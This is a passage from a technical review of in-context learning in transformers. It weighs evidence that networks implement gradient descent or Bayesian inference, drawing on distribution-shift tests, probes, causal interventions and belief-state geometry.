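N is the number of training steps. ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, and ΔK is M's complexity minus G's. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a short program for each predictor, compressed it together with any data it needs, and raised the compressed file's size to a power β. The file for M grows with the number of tasks because it has to include all of them, while the file for ridge regression stays the same size.

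Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the network switches to memorising. A longer list of tasks delays the switch by raising ΔK and lowering ΔL. Because of the exponent, the delay grows faster than the ratio of ΔK to ΔL. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling that ratio would make the switch come four times as late.

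The model has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80% of the combinations of training time and task count, and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 configurations that varied in network width, prompt length and problem size, with 11 training runs per configuration. In linear regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was correspondingly lower.

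This is impressive for a model that uses three numbers and no access to the weights. The complexity estimate is its weakest part, because a short computer program may be hard for a transformer to implement. The estimate failed in three of the classification configurations, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalising program's size by five to restore the fit. Their model also covers only prompts from the training tasks, whereas generalising is of practical interest for new tasks.

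Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge. They use a relative distance, which is 0 for a network that matches ridge and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor:

½ [1 + (distance to ridge − distance to memorising) / distance between the two]

Suppose the two predictors are 0.40 apart, and during training a network's distance to ridge falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Its relative distance rises from 0 to 0.10, even though the network has moved closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, and they expect a long enough run to end in memorising.

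Both observations can be true, since Raventós and colleagues measured the absolute distance to ridge. The prediction about very long runs is an extrapolation. The two groups also used different noise levels. With 8 dimensions, the noise variance was 0.25 for Raventós and colleagues and about 0.03 for Wurgaft and colleagues, and less noise makes the stored tasks easier to tell apart. Nobody has shown a network trained on 2¹⁵ tasks returning to memorising under the original conditions.

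### Moving the inputs

The other way to separate candidates is to keep training fixed and change the test prompts. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained 12- and 16-layer transformers on regression with 10 inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At test time, they raised the mean of every input to 2, and then to 4. These shifts are large, increasing the average squared length of an input vector from 10 to 50 and then to 170.

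They compared the transformers with a simpler network that treats the examples as an unordered set. The transformers were closer to least squares on ordinary prompts. With a mean of 2, the transformers' performance declined less sharply than the simpler network's, and with a mean of 4, neither type of network could learn in context. A network's ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict its ranking on shifted ones.

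In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) changed the test inputs without changing their size. They split a 20-dimensional input space into two perpendicular 10-dimensional halves and trained a GPT-2-style transformer only on inputs from one half. The hidden weights could point in any direction, and there was no noise. They then tested the network on inputs from the trained half, the unseen half and the whole space.

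Least squares works on all three tests because its formula has no preferred directions. The transformer did well on the trained half and much worse on the other two tests. When Hill and colleagues gradually blended the two halves, the error also rose gradually. They also checked whether the transformer ignored the unseen directions and applied least squares to the rest, but its errors did not match that procedure's either.

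In a second version they restricted the hidden weights to one half and left the inputs free. The results were very similar, and Hill and colleagues draw the same conclusion from both. For least squares that is reasonable. For the Bayesian account the two versions are quite different:

- If the weights in training always lie in one half, a Bayesian predictor has a prior that excludes all others. It fails on weights from the unseen half too, just as the networks of Xie and colleagues failed on concepts that were absent from training.
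- If only the inputs are restricted, the prior on the weights is still the full Gaussian. The ideal Bayesian predictor is then least squares on any input, so a network that fails on the unseen half is not computing it there.

The log-loss argument gives no guarantee about prompts that never occur in training, so the second failure doesn't contradict it. But the failure does mean that a match can be claimed only for the kind of inputs the network was trained on.

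Hill and colleagues also trained a network on noisy outputs and tested it on noiseless ones. It did about as well as ridge regression, and worse than least squares or a network trained without noise. They present this as further evidence of dependence on the training data. The result also fits the Bayesian account well, because a Bayesian predictor that expects noise would behave like ridge regression on such prompts.

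Their title is based partly on a comparison on the training distribution, where least squares, given more than 20 examples, had an error several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. Garg and colleagues had also reported a gap. The gap rules out an exact implementation of least squares, but ridge regression also had a far larger error than least squares in the same comparison. When the correct error is zero, any small imprecision makes the ratio between the errors enormous. The failure on the unseen half is better evidence because the network's errors there are large in absolute terms.

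### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked for something inside the network that distinguishes the prompts it can handle. For each prompt, they took the residual-stream vectors at the input positions, just before the final readout, and stacked them into a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the directions in which the vectors are largest, in descending order.

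On prompts like those in training, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same two for every prompt. On prompts from the unseen half, the vectors spread over more directions, which varied from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call the stable pair a spectral signature. They used it to define a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts, and these are the percentages that fell inside:

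| Network | Prompts from the first half | Prompts from the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first half only | 94.5% | 19.4% |
| Trained on the whole space | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Prompts with a stronger signature had a lower loss. But the correlation is across prompts from both halves, and the halves already differ in both loss and signature, so it doesn't show that the signature predicts which familiar prompts the network will get wrong.

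The signature is a promising way to flag unfamiliar prompts, but it provides little evidence about which algorithm the network runs. The readout computes the network's answer, a single number, from one fixed direction, so any procedure that reliably writes its result along that direction would produce a similar signature.

### Would gradient descent have passed?

A transformer's failure on a test is evidence against the claim that it runs a particular algorithm only if that algorithm would have passed. Least squares would have passed all of these tests, but gradient descent might not have, because a trained network has to store the step size in its weights, and training sets it to a value that suits the training inputs.

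For the loss used here, gradient descent converges only if the step size is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. In the experiment of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, λ is about 1 for a long prompt of ordinary inputs, and one step of size 1 almost solves the problem. If all 10 input coordinates have mean 4, λ is about 1 + 10 × 16 = 161, and gradient descent diverges at any step size above 0.012. With a mean of 2, the limit is still only 0.049. Gradient descent tuned to the training inputs would therefore fail too. It failed in the same way when von Oswald and colleagues changed the scale of the inputs, as did their one-layer networks.

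Given this reply, the failures don't refute the claim, but they don't support it either. A step size of 1 would multiply the error along the shifted direction by −160 at every step. GPT-2-style networks couldn't reproduce that growth, because they normalise each vector before the final readout, which caps the size of their predictions. The cap would also make them fail on large enough outputs, whatever algorithm the earlier layers ran.

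The failure in Hill and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain by step size. Inputs from the unseen half have the same size and spread as those from the trained half, so a step size that suits one suits the other. Plain gradient descent would have passed the test, so the transformer's failure is evidence against the claim that it runs plain gradient descent.

Failure on inputs that training didn't cover doesn't count against the claim that a transformer runs preconditioned gradient descent with a learned preconditioner. Suppose a network with two inputs takes one such step, and the second input is always 0 in training. The preconditioner is a 2 × 2 matrix, but only its top-left entry affects predictions during training, so the training loss doesn't depend on the other three. If the bottom-right entry is 0, the network takes a correct gradient step along the first input but predicts 0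 for any prompt that uses only the second.

This defence weakens the claim that the network runs gradient descent. A preconditioner fitted to the training inputs makes the algorithm part of what the network has learned about those inputs. Running gradient descent then no longer implies that the network can learn from whatever examples it receives, which is much of what makes the claim interesting.

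A fairer test would fit the candidate algorithm's step sizes and preconditioner on the training distribution, freeze them, and compare the size and direction of its errors with the network's on shifted prompts. Hill and colleagues' gradient-descent baseline does not meet this standard because it has no learned preconditioner and starts from random weights, whereas the constructions usually start from zero.

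### Can any result refute a Bayesian claim?

Defenders of the Bayesian account can also avoid refutation by changing the prior. If a network stops behaving like the memorising predictor, they can say that its prior was really the Gaussian, and if its answers fall between those of the two predictors, they can propose a mixture. Some prior will always fit if any prior is allowed, so the claim doesn't rule anything out.

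The Bayesian claim becomes testable once the prior is chosen independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. The training distribution is the simplest choice, but Raventós and colleagues show that it gives the wrong predictions above the threshold. Their blurred list of tasks also failed. A Gaussian prior fits the same networks well, but this only redescribes the result unless one can also explain why a network trained on a finite list of tasks should have that prior.

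Wurgaft and colleagues offer such an explanation by adding a second prior, which is over predictors instead of tasks and favours simple predictors. They argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. They leave themselves less room to pick convenient assumptions than this question might suggest. File compression determines most of the second prior, and they tested the three fitted numbers by predicting results that were not used in the fitting, so poor predictions would have counted against the model.

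Two 2026 papers constrain the prior in other ways. One derives numerical predictions from a known prior before testing the network, and the other tries to infer the prior from the network.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on artificial sources whose family and prior they had specified, then changed the sources at test time. The Bayesian predictor kept its original assumptions, so it gave a definite prediction for each change, including how badly the network should do. One of these changes was the test with scrambled token labels, in which the transformer lost almost exactly as much as predicted.

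Another experiment used the same kind of source, whose tokens are pairs of independent symbols, each with its own table of transition probabilities. After 256 tokens, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both tables without signaling the change. No source in the training family ever changes, so the Bayesian predictor keeps its old counts, which a predictor told about the change could discard. It therefore recovers slowly, as new evidence outweighs the old. The transformer's loss jumped and then slowly declined, matching the Bayesian predictor's.

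Because the two symbols are independent, replacing both tables should add exactly twice as much loss as replacing one. At token 1,024 the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits per token, and the transformer's was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two symbols separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The match over the whole recovery is therefore better evidence for the Bayesian description.

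Another test measures predictions at a token's first appearance, before the sequence has shown what follows it. In one source, certain successors tend to be more likely after any token, so what followed other tokens helps predict what follows a new one. Transformers trained on this source came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian prediction in every condition tested. A second source has no such shared tendency, and a transformer trained on it predicted almost uniformly, gaining less than 0.0005 bits over a uniform guess. Always favouring frequent tokens would have improved predictions on the first source and worsened them on the second.

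They also measured how much a transformer gains from token order by comparing it with an otherwise identical transformer trained on shuffled sequences. When order carried no information, using it slightly increased the loss of both the transformer and the Bayesian predictor. For a source where order was informative, the gain after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor.

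Together these results are hard to explain by choosing a prior afterwards, because a single prior, fixed before the tests, had to predict gains, losses and slow recoveries. But the sources are small, with at most 64 symbols, and every training sequence had new parameters. There was therefore no finite list to memorise, and the two predictors that Raventós and colleagues compared would have been the same. The experiments show that transformers can follow a known prior closely, but not which prior a network adopts when its training tasks are only a sample.

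### Reading a network's prior

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) address that question directly in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences whose hidden task is drawn from a prior, like most of the networks discussed here.) They object to comparing predictions because different beliefs can lead to the same average prediction.

Suppose a regression task has two weights, and the only example so far has inputs (1, 1) and output 1. With a Gaussian prior and little noise, the posterior has a single peak at the weights (0.5, 0.5). If the prior instead favours weights of exactly zero, the posterior has two peaks, near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is still (0.5, 0.5). For a query with inputs (1, −1), both posteriors therefore give a mean prediction of 0, but the most likely outputs are near 0 under the first and near 1 or −1 under the second.

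Networks trained on squared error, like those of Raventós and colleagues, output only the average, so comparing their predictions with ridge regression can't distinguish these two beliefs, no matter how many prompts we use with this one example.

Aswadi and colleagues instead let the network generate long continuations and estimate the hidden task from each one. If the network has learned to predict coin flips, for example, they start from an empty prompt, let it produce a long run of flips and record the share of heads. The distribution of this share over many runs approximates the network's prior on the coin's bias. Runs that start from a prompt containing flips give its posterior. The method, called predictive Monte Carlo, needs only the network's next-token probabilities.

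They first tried it on a transformer trained on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. From an empty prompt, the recovered prior was close to uniform. From a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the recovered posterior was close to the exact one, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. This considerably restricts the choice of prior, because the empty prompt determines it and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior for every other prompt. The network can fail to match that posterior.

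Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains. For regression, they made the network output probabilities for a range of possible values instead of a single number. The recovered beliefs still showed the switch from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew, and the later return to memorising at intermediate numbers of tasks. The effect that Raventós and colleagues found is therefore not an artefact of comparing averages.

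The method depends on a theorem by de Finetti. If the order of the observations doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, the sequence behaves as though someone had drawn a hidden task from a prior and generated every observation from it. (A related theorem covers Markov chains.) Exact Bayesian predictors for coins and urns give the same observations the same probability in any order, but a trained transformer may not. To the extent that its probabilities depend on order, the spread of its continuations is not a posterior for any fixed prior.

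## Evidence from inside the network

A network's predictions, even the long continuations that Aswadi and colleagues sampled, don't reveal how the network computes them. To show that it runs a particular algorithm, researchers need three kinds of evidence from the activations:

- Presence: the algorithm's intermediate quantities are there.
- Order: they arise in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
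- Control: changing one of them changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

The probes of Akyürek and colleagues gave evidence that certain intermediate quantities are present in the network and appear in a particular order, but not that they control the output. Todd and colleagues showed that function vectors control the output, but not how the network computes those vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues could compare a trained layer's weights with hand-built ones. This is stronger evidence because the weights determine every intermediate step, but it requires an existing construction of the same shape as the trained network.

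### Why probes are not enough

A probe can recover a quantity from a network's activations even if the network never computes that quantity. Suppose calculator B, which multiplies by doubling, always multiplies by 47. Given 23, it never computes 23 × 7 = 161, the first step of long multiplication. But it does store the 23, so a linear probe that multiplies the stored number by 7 will find 161. The same probe will find the right partial product for every other input.

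An intervention reveals the mistake. Raising the probe's reading from 161 to 168 requires changing the stored 23 to 24, which raises B's answer by 47. If B were doing long multiplication, changing the 161 to 168 would raise the answer by 7.

The way researchers fit a probe can add to the problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed linear probes fitted by least squares. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

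weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 2. Another direction hardly varies and has no effect on the output, but it has variance 0.0001 and, for whatever reason, a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary least squares gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.01.

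Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in the language model Llama 2 7B. They fitted probes for the birth years of named people, then copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person to another. With the least-squares probe, this moved the predicted decade no closer to the second person's, but with a ridge probe, it roughly halved the squared error.

### What interventions add

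Research on causal abstraction defines the requirement of control precisely. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) summarises its question as whether neural variables "realize the intervention structure of a higher-level model". In a typical test, a researcher records an activation on one prompt and inserts it while the network processes a second prompt. The researcher also runs the algorithm on the second prompt, with the corresponding quantity set to its value from the first. If the algorithm describes the network faithfully, the two outputs agree.

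More than one description of a network can pass an intervention test. In the coin counter, changing the stored number from −1 to 2 raises the predicted probability of heads from 0.320 to 0.765. The same change can be described as raising the posterior log-odds by 3 ln 4. No intervention can separate these two descriptions, because the posterior log-odds are always the stored number multiplied by ln 4.

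Different algorithms can also pass the same test if the data don't distinguish between them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested three rival methods for predicting hidden Markov processes. Interventions based on all three strongly affected the language models' outputs when the hidden state changed quickly, but when it changed slowly, interventions based on the method that combines several recent tokens had a distinctly stronger effect than the other two. The paper also reports that in the model OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the exact posterior well, but replacing the entire activation had no effect on the output.

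Interventions can also mislead when they push activations to values that never occur naturally. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Emneby and colleagues, warn that such values can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Copying a value from another real prompt reduces this risk.

### Belief states in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for Bayesian posteriors inside small transformers. Their main example is Mess3, a hidden Markov process with three hidden states and three tokens. In their version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, then emits the token that matches its state with probability 0.85.

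An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, meaning the posterior probability of each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving between states and emitting token x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

If the three states are equally likely at first, seeing token A changes their probabilities to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The state may then change, which makes the probabilities about (0.77, 0.11, 0.11). If the next token is B, they become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

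The three probabilities sum to one, so every belief is a point in a triangle. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating these maps produces a fractal. The theory therefore predicts a specific shape before anyone examines the network.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on next-token prediction, then used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional activations a to the beliefs b, with b ≈ Wa + c. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

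Beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent in Mess3, so the network might represent only the probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor has to remember it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

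This is good evidence that the network represents the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task without a linear representation, so the result was not guaranteed. But they acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating.

There is a reason to doubt that it updates them in the textbook way. Bayes' rule goes through the tokens one at a time, while an attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do instead. It could take the prior belief π and add a separate correction for each earlier token z_s:

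π + Σ_s [P(current state | z_s) − π]

In Mess3, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The sum of these corrections approximates Bayes' rule. If x is 0.15 and tokens match their state with probability 0.6, then after five As in a row the sum gives the matching state a probability of 0.90, while Bayes' rule gives 0.81.

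Piotrowski and colleagues found both shapes in trained one-layer transformers. The approximate beliefs appeared after attention, and the feed-forward layer then transformed them into the exact ones. The attention weights decayed at the predicted rate, almost regardless of the tokens. The theory also predicts that one attention head will not be enough when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a token's influence has to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did worse in this case, and a second head fixed the problem.

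These results are good evidence that the beliefs are present in the network and computed in the expected order, because the theory predicts the intermediate shape, which differs from the final one. The match was closest for a middle range of token reliabilities, and it is still unclear how the feed-forward layer does its part. Piotrowski and colleagues did not change the beliefs to test whether they control the model's output.

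Emneby and colleagues used linear probes to read beliefs from the activations of Shai and colleagues' original network, then steered the activations along the probes to see whether the predictions changed. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering along it had virtually no effect on the predictions. About 92% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction along which the activations hardly varied. They then tried ridge probes with different penalties and chose the one that steered best. Its error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times that of the least-squares probe, but steering along it changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires.

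So this network uses something close to the belief triangle. But Emneby and colleagues intervened at the end of the network, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent. Their test shows that the output depends on these directions, but not that the network uses its belief at one step to compute its belief at the next.

All these networks were trained on the process they were tested on, so they had to infer a hidden state but not a new task. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Patching or steering the activations to the appropriate belief left the predictions about as good as before, while moving the activations to an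 unrelated belief made the predictions much worse.

This is evidence that ordinary language models represent beliefs, and some evidence that these representations affect the models' predictions. It doesn't establish how the models update the beliefs. In the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were only about as accurate as those of a method that uses the last 4 to 11 tokens, so a summary of recent tokens is still a plausible alternative explanation.

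### How far accuracy goes

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* puts more weight on the accuracy of the predictions. It tests small transformers on tasks with a known posterior and far too many cases to memorise. In one task, each sequence gradually reveals a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with probability 1/4, so the remaining uncertainty, or entropy, is 2 bits. Another task uses sequences generated by five-state hidden Markov models. Each sequence has a header that encodes the probabilities of the hidden Markov model behind it, so the network has to track the state but doesn't have to learn the rules from examples.

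The main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the network's predictions and that of the exact posterior. It was 0.003 bits for the matching task and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov task, close to the 0.001 to 0.0001 bits given in the paper's summary. Two different predictions can have the same entropy, as 90% and 10% do with 10% and 90%, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. These were very close too.

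They repeated the tests with an LSTM, a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) and Mamba, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input. A third task measured recall of 16 arbitrary pairs.

| Network | Matching, error in bits | Hidden Markov, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
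| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The researchers conclude that Bayesian inference has separable parts. An LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed, Mamba can also follow a changing state, and a transformer can do both and look up arbitrary items. The results in the table fit this conclusion, though the researchers note that different training might narrow the gaps. Training evidently matters a lot. The transformer in the table has about as many parameters as the one with an error of 0.000075 bits, but its error on the hidden Markov task is roughly 650 times as large.

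In the matching task, accuracy alone is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a network can compute the exact posterior without representing any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. It only has to rule out the outputs that have already appeared and divide the probability evenly among the others.

The hidden Markov task has no shortcut as simple as that, so high accuracy there does rule out crude heuristics. But Mamba, which has no attention, outperformed the comparable transformer, and the paper attributes this to "qualitatively different mechanisms". An even better comparison is between the full transformer and a variant trained without attention in its top two layers. The variant's error was only 0.0016 bits on sequences of the training length, 20, but at length 50 it was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full network. Two networks can therefore both be accurate to about a thousandth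 of a bit on sequences of the training length and still compute their answers differently.

The full network's small errors on longer sequences are better evidence for a step-by-step method than its accuracy at length 20. But its error grew almost 400-fold between lengths 20 and 50, so it doesn't run an exact version of the standard recursive algorithm.

The paper proposes that the first layer assigns separate directions to the hypotheses, the middle layers narrow attention to those still possible, and the late layers refine the probabilities. In the matching task, attention did become more selective with depth, and late in training the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold.

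The evidence for the first stage is weak. The first layer's keys for different tokens had an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with the paper's figure of 0.082 for random vectors. But independent Gaussian vectors in 192 dimensions average about 0.058, so the keys are hardly closer to perpendicular than random vectors are.

The evidence of presence is partial, since entropy only summarizes the posterior, and the evidence of order is suggestive. There is no direct evidence of control, because removing a layer shows that the network depends on it, but not that changing a belief would change the output as Bayes' rule predicts. The paper describes its claim as one about "the input-output function", so in this report's terms it is a claim of functional equivalence.

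### Tracking a hidden cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested for control much more directly. Its data come from three contexts, each with its own tokens. In every context, a cause is either plus or minus, and each of its two effects has the same sign as the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The network receives the cause and the two effects in random order and learns to predict the next token.

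If both effects come first, an ideal predictor has to infer the cause from them. The hypothesis is that the network tracks the cause's log-odds. With λ = ln[p/(1 − p)], one plus effect gives log-odds of λ, two give 2λ, and one plus and one minus give 0. For p = 0.8, this is the same calculation as in the two-coin example.

The researchers trained 45 networks, each with two layers and only 4,051 parameters. In one of three contexts, they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects, and they varied which context this was. To get the missing case right, a network had to apply what it learned in the other two contexts.

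The networks do use an odd shared mechanism. In all three contexts, the same direction in the token vectors distinguishes plus from minus. One attention layer roughly averages the two observed tokens, so two plus effects give the same value along this direction as one, and a plus and a minus cancel. At this point the network represents whether the evidence favors plus or minus, but not how strongly.

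The final normalisation layer supplies most of the missing strength. The activations also encode which of the three variables have appeared, using three vectors that sum to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus half the third, so the whole activation vector is shorter when two effects have appeared. Normalisation divides by the vector's size, so a shorter vector gives larger log-odds. If the size halved, the log-odds would double from λ to 2λ.

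Mohammadpour and Franke then added different amounts along the plus–minus direction, just after attention. Bayes' rule predicts the effect on two outputs at once, because a change in the belief about the cause should also change the prediction for the effect that hasn't appeared yet:

tanh(Λ_effect / 2) = (2p − 1) tanh(Λ_cause / 2)

Here Λ stands for log-odds. With p = 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a plus cause to 0.94 should raise that of a plus effect to about 0.76. The two predictions closely followed the formula as they changed, most closely in the context with p = 0.9. Matching the formula is a much stricter test than checking that an intervention changes the answer.

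The mechanism generalised only in part. In the context with the missing case, the networks correctly predicted that the cause would come next, and the evidence pointed in the right direction. But the log-odds after two matching effects fell short of 2λ, because the activation vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The average divergence from the Bayesian prediction there was about ten times the overall average, though far below that of a random baseline.

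This study provides all three kinds of evidence: the belief is present, it emerges in the expected place between the token vectors and the output, and changing it has the predicted effects. The network doesn't add up log-likelihoods, which is the standard textbook calculation, so "Bayesian" describes the meaning and role of its internal quantity better than it describes the arithmetic. The network also never has to combine more than two effects, and the networks learned each p during training. They infer a hidden value within a familiar task, which is a weaker ability than learning a new task from examples.

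### Inference spread over layers

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) return to linear regression with hidden weights w, and limit how many numbers attention can pass on from the examples. Each number is an average of y(k·x) over the examples, for some vector k. When the inputs x are standard Gaussian, this average is a noisy measurement of k·w. A one-layer network's measurements are all fixed in advance, while a deeper network's later measurements can depend on the results of earlier ones.

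With a Gaussian prior on w, choosing each measurement after seeing earlier results has no advantage, because the remaining uncertainty depends on what is measured, not on the results. Raj and Reddy therefore designed a tree-shaped prior. The sign of the first weight determines which of two other weights is nonzero, the sign of that one determines which of the next four is nonzero, and so on. A three-level tree has seven weights, only three of which are nonzero in any one task. A network that measures one weight per layer can follow the path and find all three.

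As a partial substitute, a single layer can measure the sum of all the weights at each level, since only one of them is nonzero. But the sum also includes the noise from all the others. In the main example, which has eight levels, noise would stop this method after about three levels and the adaptive method after about six.

The trained networks behaved much as predicted. With the Gaussian prior, one-layer and deep networks with the same total number of measurements had about the same error. With the tree prior, the deep network clearly beat both one-layer networks and the best fixed set of measurements that Raj and Reddy could find. It still did worse than the simple adaptive strategy, so training did not find the best solution.

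To test whether early results control later measurements, they took the keys that determine what the network measures in one task and inserted them while it processed another. The error rose sharply if the two tasks' paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. If the paths separated late, or the replacement began in a late layer, it had little effect. One would expect this pattern if early results do control later measurements.

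The study has good evidence of order and control, though the intervention tests the pattern of errors rather than an exact predicted output. The evidence of presence is more indirect, because the main architecture has a built-in separate internal state, which its feed-forward layers use to set the keys. Raj and Reddy repeated the intervention on a conventional linear transformer. Depth also helped in conventional networks with softmax attention.

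They describe such networks as capable of a "much richer class" of algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent. This is right for their task, because gradient descent on the squared error doesn't use the tree, and a fixed preconditioner can reflect only how much each weight varies, not which weights are nonzero together. As this implies, the one-layer network without feed-forward blocks, which can do no more than a preconditioned step, had higher error. The deep network fits the Bayesian account better, but it makes a series of increasingly specific measurements rather than reweighting a list of hypotheses after each example.

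## Tests on pretrained language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained on the same kind of task they were later tested on. Language models are trained on general text, so they need not treat a prompt as a regression problem or as independent draws from one source. To test either account on these models, researchers usually derive a property that gradient descent or Bayesian inference must have, then check whether the model has it.

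### Looking for the construction in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues tested their strong hypothesis, that in-context learning in any pretrained model is equivalent to gradient descent, by first examining the weights. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the key and query matrices keep only the x-part of each vector, so almost all their entries are zero. Token vectors in the language model LLaMA-7B have 4,096 entries. If x and y each had that many entries, all but 4,096 of a key matrix's 8,192² entries would be zero, which is more than 99.99% of them. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero than this.

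The number of zeros in a matrix is weak evidence because it depends on the coordinates. The matrix [1, 0; 0, 0] keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. If a network stores the same data rotated by 45 degrees, the equivalent matrix is [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5], which has no zeros. A better test would use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of the matrix.

Shen and colleagues also object that the construction's projection matrix contains η/n, where n is the number of examples, so the matrix would have to change with n. Softmax attention largely avoids this problem because it takes an average instead of a sum. Third, they point out that the language model GPT-J kept about the same in-context accuracy during part of its training while its weights kept changing. This shows that many sets of weights support the ability, but that is compatible with gradient descent,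 since many sets of weights can implement the same gradient step.

### Shuffling the examples

Their main argument is about the order of the examples. Suppose that prompting a model with a list of examples always gives the same output as training it on that list with algorithm A. If σ₁ and σ₂ are two orders of the same examples, then for any query x

M(σ₁, x) − M(σ₂, x) = M_A(σ₁)(x) − M_A(σ₂)(x)

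Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so reordering the training data has no effect. If reordering a prompt changes the output at all, prompting isn't exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same 8 examples from AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, in 10 different orders. The output probabilities varied considerably with the order. The theorem also applies to gradient descent on a smaller model hidden inside the network, because averaging the gradient removes the effect of order there too.

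However, the theorem assumes that nothing else in the network responds to order. A hidden model would learn from features that earlier layers compute, which can depend on a token's position and on what came before it. A gradient descent step that ignores order could therefore still produce different answers for different orders. The theorem rules out gradient descent as the explanation for the whole effect of a prompt, but some layers could still perform it.

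Some forms of gradient descent also depend on the order of the examples. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) analysed the construction of von Oswald and colleagues under a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. With enough layers, it converges to the result of online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example in turn. Suppose two examples both have the input 1, but one has the output 2 and the other 4. If every position can attend to all the examples, the network converges to the least-squares weight, 3. With the causal mask, it converges to whichever output comes last.

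Most language models have a causal mask. According to *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024), such models are more sensitive to the order of examples than models that let the examples attend to each other. So we would expect a gradient-based mechanism in a causal model to be sensitive to order, but many other mechanisms would be too.

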